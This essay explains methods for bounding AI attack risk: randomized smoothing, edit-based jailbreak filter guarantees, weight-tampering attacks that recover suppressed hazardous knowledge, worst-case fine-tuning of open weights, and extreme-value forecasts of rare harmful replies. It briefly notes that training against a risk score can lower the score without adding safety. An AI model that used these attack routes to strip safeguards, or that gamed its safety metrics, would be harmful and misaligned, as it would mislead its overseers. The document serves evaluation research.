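Developers could keep models like Mythos 5 and give them, unlabeled, to the teams that audit new ones. Establishing a high q1 would take many such models, since even a perfect record on ten would show only that the rate is above about 74%. The estimate would also be somewhat too high, because every model in the collection would have a flaw that someone had already found.

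## Restricted cases in which an ordering exists

Researchers have found partial orders of attacks on AI models based on the size of the change to an input, the tester's access to the model, and the number of queries users send, but nothing orders attacks as neatly as weight orders the loads on a ladder.

### Small changes to a picture

An attacker can often make an image classifier mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for anyone to notice. If the classifier's label for a picture stays the same under every change up to some size, it also stays the same under every smaller change, because the larger set of changes contains the smaller one. Nobody can test every change in the set, so the guarantee requires a proof.

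Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved one for a method that wraps an ordinary classifier in a "smoothed" one. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, runs the ordinary classifier on all of them, and returns the most common label. Let s be the noise level, pA the probability of the most common label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. No change smaller than R can then alter the smoothed classifier's label, where

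R = (s/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. If s is 0.5, pA is 0.99 and pB is 0.01, then R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel's brightness, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of size 1.0 could turn one pixel from black to white or alter 1,000 pixels by 8 steps out of 255 each.

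The proof works because a small change to the picture only slightly shifts the distribution of noisy copies. In the worst case, a change of size d lowers the share of copies with the original label from pA to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/s), where Φ converts a position on the bell curve into a probability. In the example, the share falls from 99% to 91% at size 0.5, 63% at size 1.0, and 50% at size 1.16, so the original label keeps its majority for any change smaller than 1.16.

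The noise resembles a proof load. In a 224-by-224-pixel color picture, noise at level 0.5 typically produces a change of size 194, more than 160 times R. If the label stays the same under these large random changes 99% of the time, it also stays the same under every change smaller than R that an attacker might choose. In the terms used for metal parts, the noise test dominates those smaller changes. The proof requires no assumptions about how the ordinary classifier works.

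A tester still has to estimate pA by sampling. If every noisy copy gets the same label, about 300 copies are enough to show with 95% confidence that pA is at least 0.99. Ten times as many would raise that bound to 0.999, but R only to 1.55.

Cohen and colleagues proved that the guarantee cannot extend beyond R, because for any larger change, some classifier with the same pA and pB would give a different label. The guarantee also covers only the picture tested, and obtaining it reduces accuracy. The table shows their results on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

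| Size of change | Label correct and guaranteed | Label correct on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

### Small changes to a prompt

Distance in pixels is a poor measure of how much a picture's meaning has changed, and the problem is worse for text. "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill a Python programmer?" differ by one word. Translating the second question into Swahili changes every word but leaves the request the same.

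A guarantee based on the number of changed words therefore covers the wrong set of prompts. It excludes the translation, and it can guarantee a mistake. If a safety filter always gives the same verdict after any one-word change, and it correctly passes the question about the process, it must also wrongly pass the one about the programmer.

Current guarantees for language models are still measured in edits. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026), the radius is the largest number of token edits that provably cannot change a filter's result. The filter classifies many random selections of a prompt's tokens and returns the most common result. Each edit can affect only the selections that include the edited token.

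In a simplified version, suppose an attacker alters 3 tokens in a 100-token prompt. In the worst case, the verdict changes for every selection that includes an altered token. The original verdict is then safe only if enough selections produced it before the attack.

| Tokens in each selection | Selections with no altered token | Agreement needed before the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73% | more than 77% |
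| 20 | 51% | more than 99% |
| 50 | 12% | no guarantee possible |

Smaller selections allow a stronger guarantee, but a filter that sees only 10 tokens out of 100 will often misjudge the prompt.

Other guarantees depend on assumptions about the attack. SmoothLLM randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the model's replies. Its guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once k characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds in practice, because the success rates of the attacks it examined fell gradually as more characters changed. The paper instead assumes that the attack fails with at least some stated probability, and uses data on known attacks to calculate how likely the defense is to work. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) also derives a guarantee on how likely a smoothing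 defense is to succeed. A guarantee fitted to known attacks is weaker than Cohen and colleagues' proof, which covers any attack within the radius, including those not yet invented.

### More access than the attacker has

Most attackers can only send prompts to a model. A tester who works for the developer can also change the model's weights (the internal numbers set in training) or its internal activity as it runs. A tester with access to the weights can do everything a user can, because the tester can leave the weights unchanged and type a prompt.

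Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, proposed using this extra access as an overload, and compared the approach to designing buildings for several times their intended load. They trained 64 versions of Meta's Llama 3 8B model to suppress hazardous biology knowledge, and added one released by another team. They tried to recover the knowledge with five prompt attacks and six kinds of tampering, and measured the results with a multiple-choice test. The table gives scores for the original model and for four of the suppression methods.

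| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two attacks that trained the model further did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks. A tester who used only prompts would have concluded that RR had removed nearly all the knowledge, when RR had mostly hidden it. TAR resisted tampering best, but it left the model barely able to write fluently.

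The UK AI Security Institute then supplied a prompt attack that most of the team had not seen. Further training did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 versions, so a developer who treated the result of further training as an upper limit would have been wrong about the other five. Even 60 out of 65 overstates the evidence, because all the versions came from one base model and 64 were snapshots from training with just eight methods. The original Llama 3 is another exception, since a prompt attack raised its score more than any tampering did.

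Tampering results can help predict how well prompt attacks work, even when they do not bound the attacks' success. When Che and colleagues added tampering results to a statistical model that predicted the success of the worst prompt attack, the correlation between prediction and outcome rose from 0.77 to 0.83. Three underlying factors accounted for 89% of the variation in how well all 11 attacks worked. The attacks therefore had a lot in common, but three factors are more than a single scale of resistance would need.

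The exceptions are possible because testers with more access don't necessarily run every attack that less access would allow. A tester who trains a model further could also try every prompt, but in practice doesn't. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that models hardened against harmful training remained vulnerable to simpler attacks that involve no training, and recommends testing for both. *TamperBench* (2026) has since tested 21 models against nine tampering attacks, a much broader sample than variants of one model.

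### OpenAI's worst-case test

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how, before the release, the company trained private copies to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

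On one set of biology questions, the release version scored zero because it refused to answer. The specially trained copy beat the human experts' baseline of about 20%. Testing only the release version would have greatly understated what someone could do with the weights.

OpenAI compared the copies with its o3 model, which it had judged to be below its "High" level of dangerous capability. The biology copy beat o3 on only one of four biology evaluations, by one point, and did about as well as o3 in outside tests. The hacking copy never beat o3, and every model tested failed the practice-network exercises unless it got hints. Other ways of improving the hacking results added at most four percentage points. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

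If OpenAI's best effort could not raise gpt-oss to the High level, an attacker with less money and skill probably couldn't either. This argument is reasonable for the attackers of the time, but it doesn't set a permanent limit. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the model's full capability, because their training data was limited and their tools were simple. Attackers' methods also improve, and a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

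### Why overloads bound capability but not propensity

OpenAI's extra training also cut the model's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero. This was useful for measuring capability, but it does not show how likely the release version is to comply, because the training produced the compliance. The same training would probably make a well-behaved model comply too. Sound and flawed models would then fail equally often (q0 would equal q1), so a failure would not show which kind of model was tested.

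A tester can tolerate this kind of error when measuring capability. If the training teaches the copy a new skill, the tester overestimates what the original can do, which is safer than underestimating it. The higher estimate may even be the right one if attackers can download the weights and teach the model the same skill. If the copy still fails after thorough training, the original would probably fail too, provided the training did not damage the copy's abilities.

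Even a pass would be hard to interpret as evidence about a model's propensity to misbehave. A model might resist training to answer hazardous biology questions and still leak passwords whenever a prompt names a particular supplier. Testers would have to train the model toward every kind of misbehavior, and each time the training could create the flaw they were looking for.

Overloads can damage metal parts too, as when the F-111's cold proof test started cracks in its wing fittings. AI developers can stress-test a copy of a model and release the original, so any damage from the test doesn't reach users. But the tester still can't tell whether a flaw in the copy was there before the test.

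Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a partial way around this problem. They also make an unsafe version of a model, but they use it to estimate how often the original would give a harmful reply to a particular prompt. They collect replies from the unsafe version and weight each one by its probability under the original divided by its probability under the unsafe version.

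Suppose the unsafe version replies harmfully half the time, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to write each of those harmful replies. The original's rate of harmful replies is then 0.5 ÷ 5,000, or 0.01%. The calculation is possible because a language model assigns a probability to every reply it could write. This gives testers an exact conversion from behavior under an overload to behavior in ordinary use, which they usually lack.

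With 500 samples, the method can estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. But each estimate applies to only one prompt, and Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. To estimate the risk in actual use, a developer also has to account for all the prompts people might send.

### Forecasting the riskiest query

A safety test might use 1,000 queries, while people send a popular model billions. The riskiest of a billion queries is at least as risky as the riskiest of any 1,000 among them, so the maximum risk cannot fall as the number of queries grows. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how fast it rises. They forecast the risk of the single worst query, whereas Best-of-N jailbreaking, described earlier, measures how many requests in a collection eventually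 succeed.

Their method has five steps:

1. For each test query, estimate the probability p that the model's reply shows the harmful behavior. This probability can be above zero even if every reply so far has been harmless.
2. Convert p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Rank the queries by score. Out of 1,000 queries, the highest score represents a 1-in-1,000 query, the second highest a 1-in-500 query, and so on.
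4. Plot the logarithm of these frequencies against the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line.
5. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score there back to a probability.

If the line is straight, each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −log p by the same number. Suppose a test finds that the 1-in-100 query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing harm and the 1-in-1,000 query has a 1-in-10,000 chance. In base 10, −log p has fallen from 6 to 4, so the forecast divides it by 1.5 again for each further tenfold increase.

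| Number of queries | Chance of harm from the riskiest | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | forecast |

A model could reply harmlessly to all 1,000 test queries and still get this worrying forecast. When a test finds no failures, the method therefore provides much more information than a failure count.

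The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. The largest values of many kinds of random quantity follow one of three patterns. The line corresponds to the Gumbel pattern, which Jones and colleagues had some reason to expect but did not prove.

The researchers tested the method on Claude models with queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Another model wrote 100,000 queries on each topic, and the researchers used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast how risky the worst of up to 90,000 would be. In the main experiment, they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer. The forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. But 72% of them came within a factor of ten, so some of the others must have missed by far more than a factor of 50.

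The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250 on average, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, the researchers counted any reply that contained a key piece of the dangerous information, and the typical error fell to a factor of about 1.5.

These forecasts are useful, but they are too low a third of the time, so they are not upper bounds. A developer could add a safety margin, but choosing one would require knowing how far off the forecast might be for a new model and new users.

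### When the line bends

The method assumes that the straight-line trend for the riskiest queries continues far beyond the test, and that users' queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method on 85,601 real prompts marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word, and made each forecast from 44 prompts. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models, by factors of 5 to 246. Larger models were not reliably easier to forecast. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the factor was 55 for the smallest, 5 for the next smallest and 246 for the largest.

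This was a severe test, because 44 prompts is less than half the smallest test set that Jones and colleagues used, and the factors come from the number of queries at which each model's forecasts were least accurate. When Schwarzer and Niekum used 5,000 prompts to forecast other quantities, such as the length and toxicity of replies, the forecasts were too high on average for four of the five quantities, so forecasts can err in either direction.

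The forecast can also fail because the test lacks a dangerous kind of prompt. If an attack makes up 0.32% of prompts, 44 test prompts have an 87% chance of containing no examples of it, while 891 prompts in use have a 94% chance of containing at least one. When the test contains no examples of the attack, the fitted line describes only the ordinary prompts.

Checking whether the line is straight takes far more data than making the forecast. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) compared the most toxic replies of a model with those of a slightly altered version of it. With 2,000 prompts, the two tails seemed to have clearly different shapes, and a standard check of the fit found no problem. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was about 30 times smaller. When Zhou converted the toxicity scores of four models to log odds, the tails came close to the Gumbel pattern,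 although two seemed to end slightly sooner. This is some support for the straight line, but only for one kind of harm and on a slightly different scale from the one Jones and colleagues used.

Schwarzer and Niekum also trained a small model both to keep a password secret and to make the forecast of its worst leak more accurate. The squared error of the forecast fell by a factor of about 60, and the worst leaks became much less likely. When they tried this kind of training on the toxic prompts, their first attempts ruined the models' ordinary replies, many of which turned into strings of asterisks. A gentler version kept the replies normal and reduced the error by a factor of about 3. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that training a model against a risk score may lower the score without making the model safer.

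### When the queries change

A developer can make test queries more representative by replaying real conversations, as in OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*. On models in the GPT-5 series, this approach predicted whether a kind of misbehavior would become more or less common in the next model, and did so better than a set of harsher prompts chosen because they had caused misbehavior before. However, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that this kind of simulation loses precision when the misbehavior is very rare.

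Even a small mismatch between test queries and real ones can spoil a forecast of rare harm. Schwarzer and Niekum proved that two sets of queries can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ enormously in their riskiest queries. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that jailbreaks or unplanned changes in how people use a model can make catastrophic failures much more common.

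Schwarzer and Niekum also derived a condition that partly restores the order. Suppose that above some level of risk, queries are at most ρ times as common in use as in the test. A developer who expects n queries can allow for the mismatch by forecasting for ρ × n queries. In the earlier example, if ρ is 10, a developer who expects 100,000 queries would use the forecast for a million, which raises the riskiest query's predicted chance of causing harm from 1 in 60 to about 1 in 15. The forecast still has its usual error, but the change in queries no longer adds to it.

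The developer still has to justify a value for ρ. Past conversations may be a good guide to what ordinary users will send, but attackers look for the model's weaknesses and share what works. If a jailbreak that made up one prompt in a million before release spreads online and becomes one in a thousand, ρ has to be at least 1,000.
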